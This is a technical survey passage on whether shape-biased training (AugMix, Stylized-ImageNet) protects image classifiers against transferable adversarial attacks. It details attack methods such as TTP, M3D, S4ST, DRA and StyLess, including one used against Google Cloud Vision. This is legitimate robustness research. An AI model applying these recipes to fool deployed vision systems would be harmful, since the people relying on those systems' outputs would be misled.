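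Umakantha and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with several kinds of augmentation, each with and without the consistency loss, to see what raises shape bias. The loss tended to raise it whichever augmentation they used. Their own method, StyleAug, produced the highest shape bias. It repaints a photograph in the style of another training photograph and blends the result about equally with the original. Replacing textures, even partially, therefore raised shape bias more than AugMix's shifts and tone changes did.

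A network can also become more robust through augmentations that don't replace textures. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested 39 alterations one at a time on ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Rotation raised average accuracy on distorted images from 38.9% to 41.7%, and horizontal shifts raised it to 42.8%. The augmented training sets were twice as large as the ordinary one, so the comparison is not perfectly fair, but it shows why better results on corrupted images are poor evidence of reduced texture use. Mummadi and colleagues made a similar point about AugMix in 2021, writing that it was unclear whether its gains came from more shape-based features or simply slightly better ones.

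### Random changes and worst-case changes

AugMix trains a network to give stable predictions when images are randomly altered. An attacker looks for the most damaging change within the perturbation budget, which random sampling has almost no chance of finding.

Suppose a simplified network's score for the correct class depends on each of n pixel values separately. Changing any value by 1 lowers the score by 1 in one direction and raises it by 1 in the other. An attacker who knows the harmful directions can change every value by 1 and lower the score by n. If the directions are random, about half the changes raise the score instead, so the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about √n.

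| Number of pixel values | Worst-case effect | Typical random effect | Random as a share of worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 150,528 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.26% |

With four values, a random attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the worst combination. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and the chance of randomly getting even 51% of the directions right is less than 1 in 100 trillion. Getting 51% right would produce only 2% of the worst-case effect. A network could therefore pass millions of random tests and still fail on a perturbation of the same size.

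AugMix explores fewer directions than changing each pixel value at random would, because about 25 random choices, such as the operations, their strengths and the blending weights, determine each version of a photograph. An attacker chooses 150,528 values separately. Most adversarial perturbations are therefore unlike anything AugMix can produce, however long training lasts.

Training for stable predictions may still give some protection by making a network less sensitive in directions that its training didn't cover. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements suggest that it does, to a limited extent. They ran a white-box attack with ε = 0.5, a tiny budget compared with the usual 16.

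| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | 31.0% |
| Adversarial training with ε = 1 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 66.4% |

AugMix was 12 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training on corrupted images but 35 points less accurate under attack. The measured accuracy under attack may be too high for all three networks, because the attack's step size was 2, four times the budget. Each step pushed nearly every changed value to an edge of the allowed range, so the attack could not make finer adjustments.

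Weak attacks have probably made other blending methods look safer than they are. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that AugMix and Mixup, which blends two different photographs, were among the better methods against a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-100, though it describes the evidence across datasets as inconclusive. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) used a many-step attack on CIFAR-10 and found Mixup the most vulnerable of the methods compared. The difference in datasets may also help explain why Mixup did worse, but AugMix's good result against a one-step attack is still weak evidence that it resists stronger ones.

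*AugMax* (2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but combines them adversarially, searching for a blend that the network handles badly. This makes the training harder, but the search covers only blends of ordinary distortions, not every possible change to the pixels.

The effect of a transferred perturbation falls between the random and worst cases. The attacker has optimised it for the surrogate, so it damages an AugMix network only to the extent that the two networks share harmful directions. If the AugMix network in the simplified example agrees with the surrogate on 55% of the directions, the perturbation has 10% of its worst-case effect, which is still about 39 times the typical effect of a random change of the same size. AugMix would have to remove nearly all of that agreement to be a good defence against transfer, and we cannot tell from its results on random corruptions whether it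 does.

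## What targeted transfer attacks achieved

Targeted attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fool AugMix and SIN-IN networks about as often as they fool ordinary networks with other architectures. The SIN model is more resistant, but the strongest attacks still make it output the attacker's chosen class for about two thirds of the images. These results test premise 4, that a network which relies less on texture is fooled less often by perturbations made on an ordinary network.

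### How the attacks work

Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), the attack by Naseer and colleagues, uses a generator network to produce the perturbed images. The attacker trains one generator for each target class, using 50,000 assorted ImageNet photographs and about 1,300 photographs of that class.

1. The generator perturbs a batch of photographs, along with randomly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of them.
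2. The surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, computes class probabilities for the perturbed images and for real photographs of the target class.
3. The training program adjusts the generator to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

With *p* for the probabilities of a perturbed image and *q* for those of a real photograph of the target class, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

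TTP's loss penalises overconfidence as well as failure. Suppose the surrogate gives a real fire truck image 80% for "fire truck", 15% for "tow truck" and 5% for a third class. A perturbed cat image that gets 70%, 20% and 10% has a loss of 0.06. One that gets 99%, 0.5% and 0.5% has a loss of 0.64, although it would score better under a plain attack's loss. Discouraging extreme confidence probably helps TTP transfer by reducing overfitting to the surrogate. The altered copies also help, raising TTP's average success on an ordinary VGG-16 from 63.5% to 78.8%.

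M3D also trains one generator per class, but its surrogates change during the attack. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, began with a bound on how often a targeted attack can fail:

$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, t) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s, t) + \sup_{h,\,h'} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h, h') + \Omega$$

The attack's failure rate on the attacked model is at most the sum of its failure rate on the surrogate, the largest share of perturbed images on which any two competent networks disagree, and a small statistical term. If the attack fails on the surrogate for 2% of images, and no two competent networks disagree on more than 10% of them, it should fail on the attacked model for at most about 12%.

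Nobody can compute the largest disagreement among all competent networks, so M3D estimates it with two. Both start as the same ordinary ResNet-50. M3D trains them to classify unaltered photographs correctly while disagreeing as much as possible about the generator's images. It then trains the generator to make both networks output the target class and agree with each other. It alternates between these two stages. The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, because two ResNet-50s may not disagree as much as a ResNet-50 and a SIN model do.

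Zhao and colleagues found that TTP and M3D cause errors about equally often, but M3D more often makes the network predict the chosen class. They also enlarged the perturbations and showed them to networks without the photographs. DenseNet-121 assigned M3D's perturbations to the target class 53.7% of the time and TTP's 34.0%. Many of the perturbations therefore contain enough features of the target class to be classified on their own.

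S4ST, the attack by Liu and colleagues, perturbs each photograph separately by gradient steps, without a generator. Before each gradient calculation, it randomly flips the picture or changes its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. It also divides the picture into six blocks and usually rescales each one by a random factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7, either shrinking the block and padding the edges or cropping part of it and enlarging the crop.

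Rescaling without the other changes raised average success on 14 ordinary networks from 0.8% to 58.2%, and the full method reached 83.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the random crops used to train nearly all image classifiers, which teach different networks the same tolerance to changes of scale. The Hermann group found that these crops also lower shape bias. S4ST takes about 1.5 seconds per image, while an M3D generator takes about ten hours to train for one target class.

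### Results on the defended networks

The table gives targeted success rates at ε = 16. The surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50, except for M3D, which uses a pair of networks that both started as an ordinary ResNet-50. The first three rows are for ResNet-50s trained in different ways, and the last row gives the range over ordinary convolutional networks with other architectures.

| Attacked network | TTP | M3D | S4ST |
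| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | 73.1% | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| SIN-IN model | 87.4% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| SIN model | 30.2% | 65.4% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary, other architectures | 78.2% to 81.6% | 92.4% to 94.4% | 85.9% to 93.9% |

The S4ST column comes from a different test. TTP and M3D aimed at ten target classes and perturbed 49,950 ImageNet validation photographs for each. S4ST used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition, each with its own assigned target. The ordinary networks in the TTP and M3D tests were VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and a wide ResNet-50, while the S4ST test used seven networks, including MobileNet and Inception.

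The 2026 version of *S4ST* also compares all three attacks on the same 1,000 photographs with the same ten target classes.

| Attacked network | TTP | M3D | S4ST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | 68.7% | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| SIN-IN model | 84.1% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| SIN model | 27.8% | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| Five other convolutional networks, ordinary training | 38.4% to 60.6% | 65.9% to 85.9% | 86.2% to 96.0% |
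| Five vision transformers, ordinary training | 11.4% to 35.6% | 41.0% to 67.7% | 66.5% to 88.0% |

M3D's small lead over S4ST against the SIN model disappears in this comparison, so the lead came from the difference in test conditions. The last row is more important because, for each attack, the SIN model's figure lies within the range for vision transformers, none of which had stylised training. A defender could apparently get about as much resistance to these attacks by switching to a transformer as by stylising the training set, but only if the attacker's surrogate is convolutional. When Liu and colleagues used a vision transformer as the surrogate, S4ST's average success rate against the other transformers was 81.6%.

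### How much AugMix protects

In the tests by Naseer's group, TTP's success rate was 5 to 9 percentage points lower against AugMix than against the ordinary networks. With M3D, the gap was 2 to 4 points. On the shared photographs, TTP and M3D fooled the AugMix network more often than they did any of the five other convolutional networks, and S4ST fooled it about as often as the most vulnerable of them. By these figures, AugMix protects little more than a change of architecture does, and sometimes less.

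The comparison is somewhat unfair to AugMix, though, because the AugMix network has the same architecture as the surrogate and the ordinary networks do not. Sharing an architecture probably helps the attacker. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained separately from the surrogate would be a better control.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues may contain something close to this. It tested neither AugMix nor stylised training, but it re-tested both generator attacks. TTP reached the chosen class on the benchmark's ResNet-50 71.1% of the time and M3D 88.5%, whereas the original papers report 97.0% and 98.3% on the surrogate itself. The rates may be lower because the benchmark recommends newer public ResNet weights, trained with stronger augmentation. If the generators used the older weights, the benchmark's figures measure transfer between two separately trained ResNet-50s. Those figures are close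 to the 73.1% and 90.1% reported for AugMix, so AugMix would have no advantage over other modern training. This explanation for the drop is a guess, and the test images also differ.

AugMix looks better when the surrogate is less similar to the attacked model. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, built a generator that can target many classes. The attacker names the class in a short phrase, such as "a photo of a sea lion". CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, turns the phrase into numbers that guide the generator. They tested it with eight target classes and two surrogates.

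| Attacked network | Surrogate: ResNet-152 | Surrogate: Inception-v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | 63.8% | 22.9% |
| SIN-IN model | 79.8% | 40.8% |
| SIN model | 29.8% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary networks, other architectures | 34.2% to 85.7% | 42.5% to 63.0% |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled the AugMix ResNet-50 about half as often as it fooled an ordinary ResNet-152, the ordinary network it fooled least often. An older generator in the same study gave nearly the same result, with rates of 22.0% for AugMix and 41.6% for ResNet-152. The two attacked networks differ in depth as well as training, so AugMix may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large suggests that it provides some protection.

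AugMix also looks better against weaker attacks. Naseer and colleagues report results for an earlier attack that pushes a network's intermediate features towards the target class. From a ResNet-50 surrogate, it succeeded 20.3% of the time against AugMix, 19.0% against an ordinary VGG-16, and 32.1% to 48.3% against four other ordinary networks. AugMix seems to remove part of what an attack relies on but leave enough for the stronger attacks to succeed.

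### How far the SIN model's resistance goes

TTP reached the chosen class less than half as often on the SIN model as on ordinary networks. This result doesn't depend on the choice of ten targets, since with 100 target classes TTP succeeded 31.0% of the time against the SIN model and between 69.6% and 77.5% against ordinary networks.

Success against the SIN model depends heavily on the attack. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of M3D to test which ones mattered. With one fixed surrogate, the generator succeeded against the SIN model 24.2% of the time. Using two surrogates that trained alongside the generator, but were not pushed to disagree with each other, raised this to 31.5%, and the full method reached 65.4%. Against DenseNet-121, the same changes raised success from 81.7% to 94.4%, so M3D's gain was much larger on the SIN model, the network least like the surrogate.

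The surrogates in M3D never trained on stylised images. By making them disagree, the attack apparently forces the generator to use patterns that affect many kinds of network, and the SIN model still responds to many of those patterns. This is hard to explain if the SIN model resists attacks by ignoring the texture in a perturbation. Either a large part of M3D's perturbations would have to be something other than texture, or the SIN model would have to still use a good deal of texture.

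S4ST succeeds more often with more computation. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten randomly transformed copies of the image at each step, its success rate against the SIN model rose from 64.1% to 79.8%. Using several surrogate networks together gave 81.6%. Neither improvement requires access to stylised images.

Naseer and colleagues also report results by target class for an ordinary VGG-16 and a VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The attack was TTP with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

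| Target class | Ordinary VGG-16 | Stylised VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goose | 84.1% | 69.6% |
| Hippopotamus | 94.9% | 68.7% |
| Snowmobile | 70.4% | 35.4% |
| Parachute | 89.8% | 33.2% |
| Street sign | 80.8% | 30.9% |
| Model T | 76.5% | 20.5% |
| Cannon | 79.5% | 17.0% |
| Fire truck | 91.5% | 15.2% |
| French bulldog | 63.7% | 11.6% |
| Grey owl | 56.7% | 1.3% |
| Average | 78.8% | 30.3% |

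If stylised training protects a network by making it ignore texture, it should help most against attacks whose target class networks recognise by texture. The owl, with its finely patterned plumage, fits this explanation. The fire truck doesn't, because it has a distinctive shape, yet the success rate of attacks targeting it fell from 91.5% to 15.2%. The hippopotamus doesn't fit either, because it has bare skin and a fairly plain outline but remained an easy target. Ten classes are too few for a firm conclusion, and the results may also depend on how often a network predicts each class, since a stylised network that rarely predicts "grey owl" would be hard to push towards it. Still, these results give little support to the idea that texture determines which attacks still succeed.

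### The SIN-IN anomaly

All three attacks fooled the SIN-IN model more often than any of the ordinary networks of other architectures. This is surprising because the model's training included ordinary images, so one would expect its resistance to lie between that of the SIN model and that of an ordinary network. The gap in success rates was widest for the baseline attack in *S4ST*, which averages and smooths the gradient but does not transform the image. Its success rate averaged 1.3% on seven ordinary convolutional networks and 0.3% on seven vision transformers, but was 33.7% on the SIN-IN model.

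One possible explanation is that the SIN-IN model shares weights with the surrogate. Its training started from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and its creators used the ResNet-50 from torchvision, one of the two public libraries from which Liu and colleagues took their networks. The surrogate may therefore be that starting network or a closely related one. A perturbation fitted too closely to the surrogate would fail on unrelated networks but could still work on a model trained from it.

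If this is right, the SIN-IN model should lose its special vulnerability when the surrogate is a network it cannot have inherited from. Fang and colleagues ran similar attacks from ResNet-152 and Inception-v3, which provide the data to check this. The weak attack in the table uses averaged and smoothed gradients in all three cases.

| Attack | Surrogate | SIN-IN model | AugMix | SIN model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
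| Weak | ResNet-50 | 33.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Weak | ResNet-152 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Weak | Inception-v3 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TTP | ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 73.1% | 30.2% |
| TTP | ResNet-152 | 72.5% | 71.0% | 24.6% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 nearly eliminated the weak attack's success on the SIN-IN model, but made much less difference for the SIN and AugMix models. TTP's success rate fell by 15 percentage points on the SIN-IN model, 6 on the SIN model and 2 on the AugMix model. The studies used different target classes, photographs and attack settings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But a general difference between the studies should have affected all three networks, and the drop was largest for the SIN-IN model, which is the one suspected of sharing weights.

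The weak attack probably reached 33.7% on the SIN-IN model because that model's training still included ordinary photographs, which helped preserve the features inherited from its ImageNet weights. The SIN model was trained only on repainted images, in which many of those features no longer helped. It also started from ImageNet weights, yet the weak attack almost never worked on it, so the starting weights alone cannot explain the 33.7%. A shared architecture alone cannot explain it either, since AugMix also uses a ResNet-50 and the weak attack reached only 3.4% on it.

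Inherited weights, however, do not explain all of the SIN-IN model's weakness. Inception-v3 has a different architecture and cannot share its weights, but the CLIP-guided attack using it as the surrogate still fooled the SIN-IN model 40.8% of the time, about as often as it fooled the ordinary ResNet-152 (42.5%). Fine-tuning the SIN-IN model on ordinary photographs raised the attack's success rate to 52.2%.

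Shared weights seem to affect the SIN model's figures less. TTP fooled the SIN ResNet-50 30.2% of the time and the stylised VGG-16, which cannot share weights with a ResNet-50 surrogate, 30.3% of the time. The partial success of attacks on the SIN model is therefore probably not due to shared weights, and training the same network from random weights might not make it much safer.

A more direct test would be to attack a network trained from random weights on both stylised and ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a ResNet-50 for their comparison with AugMix. If the weak attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time against it, that would confirm the shared-weights explanation.

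### Comparison with adversarial training

The same studies attacked ResNet-50s that had been adversarially trained with very small budgets. The papers list two of these budgets as 0.5 and 1, values that make sense only on the 0 to 255 scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any photograph uniform grey, and no classifier could learn to withstand that. The attacks at ε = 16 were therefore 32 and 16 times as large as these training budgets.

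The other two budgets, 0.1 and 0.5, limit the total size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually measure this with pixel values from 0 to 1. With that convention, a total size of 0.1 equals a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale. The S4ST perturbations had an average total size of 23.6, more than 200 times the 0.1 budget.

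The last two columns of the table give S4ST's targeted and untargeted success rates. The untargeted rate counts only photographs the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | TTP, ε = 16 | TTP, ε = 32 | S4ST, chosen class | S4ST, any wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIN model | 60.2% | 30.2% | 41.5% | 64.1% | 92.3% |
| Adversarial, 0.5 per pixel value | 73.7% | 4.6% | 46.8% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
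| Adversarial, 1 per pixel value | 72.0% | 0.6% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 31.0% |
| Adversarial, total of 0.1 | 74.8% | 45.4% | 76.0% | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial, total of 0.5 | 73.2% | 2.0% | 30.9% | 13.7% | 54.5% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 1 nearly stopped the targeted attacks at ε = 16 and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Stylised training lowered it by 16 points and gave much less protection. M3D, which more than doubled TTP's success rate against the SIN model, reached only 0.9% against the network adversarially trained with a budget of 1. On these figures, stylised training is a poor choice for anyone whose main concern is targeted transfer, even if it takes less compute.

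The exception is the network trained with a total budget of 0.1. TTP and S4ST both fooled it more often than they fooled the SIN model, and S4ST reached 89.2%, close to its results on ordinary networks. A network trained only on almost invisible perturbations gains little against large ones. The same limit appears at the larger budget of ε = 32, where TTP reached the chosen class slightly more often on the network trained with 0.5 per pixel value than on the SIN model.

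Every defence looks weaker on the untargeted measure, which counts any error and not just predictions of the chosen class. S4ST caused errors on 98.8% of AugMix's previously correct predictions, 99.9% of the SIN-IN model's and 92.3% of the SIN model's. The weak attack caused errors on the SIN model 51.6% of the time, although it almost never produced its chosen class there. The network trained with a budget of 1 almost never predicted the chosen class, but S4ST still changed 31.0% of its correct answers.

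Liu and colleagues also tested three Inception-type networks that had used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made on other networks. This comes closer to preparing for a transfer attack than stylised training does. S4ST made these networks predict the chosen class 12.4% to 42.3% of the time with a single ResNet-50 surrogate, and 30.5% to 70.8% with several surrogates.

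## Untargeted attacks and the effect of a better surrogate

Stylised training and AugMix give some protection against perturbations made on an ordinary surrogate, but an attacker can remove most of it by retraining the surrogate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this with the Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA) in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. Without using stylised images, DRA caused errors on about 98% of images for each of the SIN, SIN-IN and AugMix models.

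### Results with an ordinary and a retrained surrogate

Zhu and colleagues perturbed 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs in ten steps, with ε = 16. Their plain attack follows the gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50. The momentum attack also averages the gradient over past steps, and the skip attack gives more weight to the connections that bypass a ResNet's layers. DRA uses the same procedure as the plain attack but computes the gradient on a retrained ResNet-50. The table gives untargeted success rates.

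| Attacked network | Plain | Momentum | Skip | DRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIN model | 34.4% | 57.0% | 49.7% | 98.1% |
| AugMix | 39.6% | 64.3% | 72.6% | 98.3% |
| SIN-IN model | 84.3% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 per pixel value | 3.6% | 27.5% | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training, 1 per pixel value | 2.9% | 17.9% | 5.4% | 63.2% |
| Ordinary VGG-19, ResNet-152 and two DenseNets | 53.0% to 61.3% | 64.3% to 73.5% | 80.3% to 88.4% | 98.3% to 99.6% |

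A model can score low under the plain attack without being well defended. Three ordinary Inception-type networks scored between 17.6% and 22.0%, lower than either AugMix or the SIN model, and a vision transformer scored 3.8%. DRA raised the transformer's score to 58.5% and the Inception-type networks' scores to at least 92.6%.

DRA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. On 500 photographs that the service had labelled correctly, the plain attack removed the correct label from its list 50.6% of the time, and DRA removed it 86.6% of the time. The attacker's chosen label appeared 8.2% of the time under the plain attack and 48.6% under DRA.

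The plain attack's success rate on the SIN-IN model fell from 84.3% with the ResNet-50 surrogate to 45.4% with a DenseNet-121 and 50.8% with a ResNet-152. Its success rate on the AugMix model changed much less, from 39.6% to 32.5% and 35.2%. This supports the idea that the SIN-IN model shares weights with the ResNet-50 surrogate. All these results come from a single study, so differences in photographs or attack settings cannot explain them.

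### How DRA retrains the surrogate

An ordinary perturbation may exploit a quirk of the surrogate and leave other networks unaffected. DRA is meant to make the surrogate's gradient follow the training photographs, which all the networks have in common.

Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability the surrogate assigns to class *y* for image *x*, and let $p_D(x|y)$ be how common image *x* is among real photographs of that class. The gradient of log $p_D(x|y)$ points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class *y*. If the gradient of $p_\theta(y|x)$ pointed the same way, an untargeted attack would move the image away from real photographs of its class, and a targeted attack would move it towards real photographs of the chosen class.

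The ideal loss is therefore the average squared difference between the two gradients. Nobody knows $p_D(x|y)$, but integration by parts removes it from the calculation, apart from a constant that training cannot affect. This leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCG}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)\big\|^2 + 2\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y|x)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over training photographs and their correct labels. The squared gradient is small where the surrogate's confidence changes slowly. The trace adds up the curvature along every pixel value, and is negative where confidence falls away on all sides, as at the top of a hill. Minimising the loss therefore puts each class's photographs on a hill of confidence that is neither too flat nor too steep.

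Suppose an image is one number, and photographs of a class have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Let the surrogate's log-probability be −*k*x²/2, so that a larger *k* makes it fall more steeply away from 0. The average squared gradient is 4*k*² and the curvature is −*k*, so the loss is 4*k*² − 2*k*. The loss is 0 at *k* = 0, where the log-probability is flat, and 2 at *k* = 1. Its minimum is −0.25, at *k* = 0.25. If the photographs follow a normal distribution, this value of *k* makes the slope of the surrogate's log-probability exactly match that of the photographs' log-density, even though computing the loss doesn't require knowing the density.

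Calculating the curvature along all 150,528 values of a real image would be too slow, so Zhu and colleagues estimate it from one random direction per image. They add six times this loss to the usual classification loss and retrain the surrogate for 20 passes through ImageNet. This took about 160 hours on one graphics processor, at about eight hours per pass, but the attacker can then use the surrogate for any image and any target class without retraining it again.

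Retraining lowers the surrogate's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 61.1%, though an attacker does not need an accurate surrogate. Bayes' rule suggests a reason for the drop. A perfect classifier's gradient equals the gradient of log $p_D(x|y)$ minus that of log $p_D(x)$, where $p_D(x)$ measures how common the image is among photographs of all classes. DRA's loss omits the second term, so it pulls the network away from the best possible classifier.

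DRA may work because its gradients follow the data, but this is less certain. Transfer dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues reversed the sign of the added loss, as their theory predicts. But the loss also penalises large gradients directly, which probably makes the surrogate smoother, and reversing the sign would undo that smoothing too. Better evidence is that perturbations made for the same photograph on different surrogates were noticeably more alike under DRA than under the plain attack, where they were almost uncorrelated.

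### Errors that the attack did not cause

The plain attack's 34.4% success rate on the SIN model probably overstates the attack's effect. Zhu and colleagues selected photographs that all their surrogates classified correctly, but did not require the SIN model to classify them correctly. That model mislabels 39.8% of all ImageNet validation photographs without any attack. A photograph that it mislabels both before and after the perturbation still counts towards the untargeted success rate, even though the attack did not cause the error.

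Let *s* be the reported success rate and *e* the share of photographs that the network mislabelled beforehand. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, its success rate on the photographs that the network had classified correctly is

$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

Suppose the SIN model mislabelled 20 of every 100 photographs before the attack and 34.4 afterwards. The attack then caused 14.4 new errors among the 80 photographs the model had originally labelled correctly, a success rate of 18%.

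The study does not report *e* for these photographs, so any corrected figure is an inference. However, the lowest score of any attack on the SIN model was 29.7%, and *e* cannot be higher than that if attacks never correct errors.

| Share mislabelled before the attack | Plain attack, corrected | DRA, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 34% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 98% |
| 20% | 18% | 98% |
| 29.7% | 7% | 97% |

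The true value of *e* may be close to the limit. Plain attacks from four different surrogates all scored between 29.8% and 34.4% on the SIN model, which is consistent with the model making most of those errors before the attack. The similarity of the scores is not conclusive, because three attacks from ResNet-152 also scored within one percentage point of each other on the SIN-IN model, at about 50%, and that model mislabels only about a quarter of validation photographs without an attack. If attacks sometimes correct errors, *e* could exceed 29.7% and the formula would understate the attack.

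AugMix probably needs a much smaller correction, because its clean accuracy is 77.5%. Even the network adversarially trained with a budget of 1, which is less accurate, scored only 2.9% under the plain attack, so it can't have mislabelled many of these photographs beforehand. If *e* is 3%, AugMix's 39.6% becomes 38%. In the raw figures the SIN and AugMix models look about equally vulnerable, but the SIN model may have been far more resistant to this attack.

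That resistance applies only to very weak attacks. The 51.6% that Liu and colleagues report for their weak attack on the SIN model excludes photographs that were mislabelled before the attack, and the attack took 900 steps instead of ten.

### Targeted attacks and a fairer control

Targeted success rates need almost no correction for a network's ordinary errors, because those errors rarely match the attacker's class. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and 300 steps, DRA made the SIN model predict the attacker's class 88.6% of the time, the AugMix model 92.2%, and the SIN-IN model 97.4%.

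Those attacks used the same architecture for the surrogate and the attacked network, which probably helped them succeed. Zhu and colleagues also made perturbations on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 and tested them on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the defended ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 is a control that the other studies lacked, since the attacked networks share an architecture and differ only in their training. The logit attack in the table uses an ordinary surrogate and raises the chosen class's score before the softmax.

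| Attacked ResNet-50 | Logit attack, DenseNet-121 | DRA, DenseNet-121 | Logit attack, VGG-19 | DRA, VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 41.7% | 92.4% | 13.6% | 84.5% |
| SIN-IN model | 17.8% | 92.9% | 4.6% | 89.3% |
| AugMix | 10.4% | 86.7% | 2.6% | 79.7% |
| SIN model | 2.3% | 78.8% | 0.8% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training, 1 per pixel value | 0.2% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 15.3% |

Both training methods clearly helped against the logit attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded a quarter as often on the AugMix model as on the ordinary network, and about one eighteenth as often on the SIN model. Even the SIN-IN model was safer than the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that its poor results elsewhere came largely from its relationship to the surrogate. Most of these differences disappeared with DRA. The SIN model's advantage over the ordinary network shrank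 to 14 percentage points when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 and 5 when it was VGG-19, while adversarial training kept most of its effect.

The DRA study appears to mislabel two other adversarially trained networks, both trained with a limit on the total size of the perturbation. It lists the limits as 0.05 and 0.1, whereas Naseer and colleagues, who created TTP, and Liu and colleagues listed theirs as 0.1 and 0.5. TTP's success rate on the network labelled 0.1 is 7.6% in the DRA study but 45.4% in the TTP study. Yet on every other attacked network that the two studies clearly share, the DRA study gives TTP the higher figure, including 57.8% instead of 30.2% on the SIN model. The simplest explanation is that the networks the DRA study labels 0.05 and 0.1 are the ones others label 0.1 and 0.5. The gap on the SIN model also means that TTP figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

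### Attacks that use style changes

Two other attacks use the central idea of stylised training. They vary the image style while making the perturbation, rather than while training a defender's network, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one style.

*StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) changes the style inside the surrogate. It inserts a layer near the start of the network that uses the AdaIN formula to replace each channel's mean and standard deviation. The attack takes the new values mostly from another randomly chosen image, then scales them by random factors between 0 and 2. The attack keeps an altered surrogate only if that surrogate still classifies the original photograph as before. Each attack step adds up the gradients from the ordinary surrogate and ten altered versions.

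With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16, StyLess raised a plain attack's untargeted success rate from 72.8% to 88.8% on VGG-19 and from 46.2% to 68.3% on Inception-v3. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, the rate on Inception-v3 rose from 55.7% to 88.7%. The gains were smaller when the attack already combined several other improvements; one such attack rose from 96.2% to 99.2% on Inception-v3. The attacked networks had classified almost all of these photographs correctly beforehand, so errors that the attack did not cause have little effect on these rates.

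Liang and Xiao conclude that perturbations rely increasingly on the surrogate's style features (colour, texture and lighting) as an attack proceeds, and that this limits transfer. Their conclusion conflicts with premise 2, because if textures carried most of the transferable effect, an attack that relied less on them should transfer less well.

Their evidence for this explanation is not strong, though. They found that the loss rose much faster on the ordinary surrogate than on the altered versions, but an attack that overfits one network would probably do worse on any altered version of it. StyLess also computes 11 gradients per step where the plain attack computes one, and averaging gradients over altered copies can help by itself. The alterations may not mainly change texture, either. Nuriel and colleagues found that swapping the same statistics between images mostly changed colour and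 brightness, and in StyLess, randomly scaling the standard deviation mattered more than randomly scaling the mean.

The STM attack in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repaints the image itself at each of its ten steps.

1. It repaints the current adversarial example in 20 random styles.
2. It blends each repainted version equally with the original photograph and adds random noise of up to 32 levels per pixel value.
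3. It averages the surrogate's gradients over the 20 blends and uses the result to update the adversarial example.

Ge and colleagues also adjusted the style-transfer network so that four ordinary classifiers could still recognise its output. They tested the effect of each part, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and adding noise in every case. The last column gives untargeted success on Inception-ResNet-v2, which was not used to adjust the style transfer.

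| Images used to compute the gradient | Recognised by ordinary networks | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not repainted | 91% | 47.1% |
| Repainted | 31% | 55.3% |
| Repainted with the adjusted network | 51% | 70.3% |
| Repainted with the adjusted network and blended | 82% | 90.1% |

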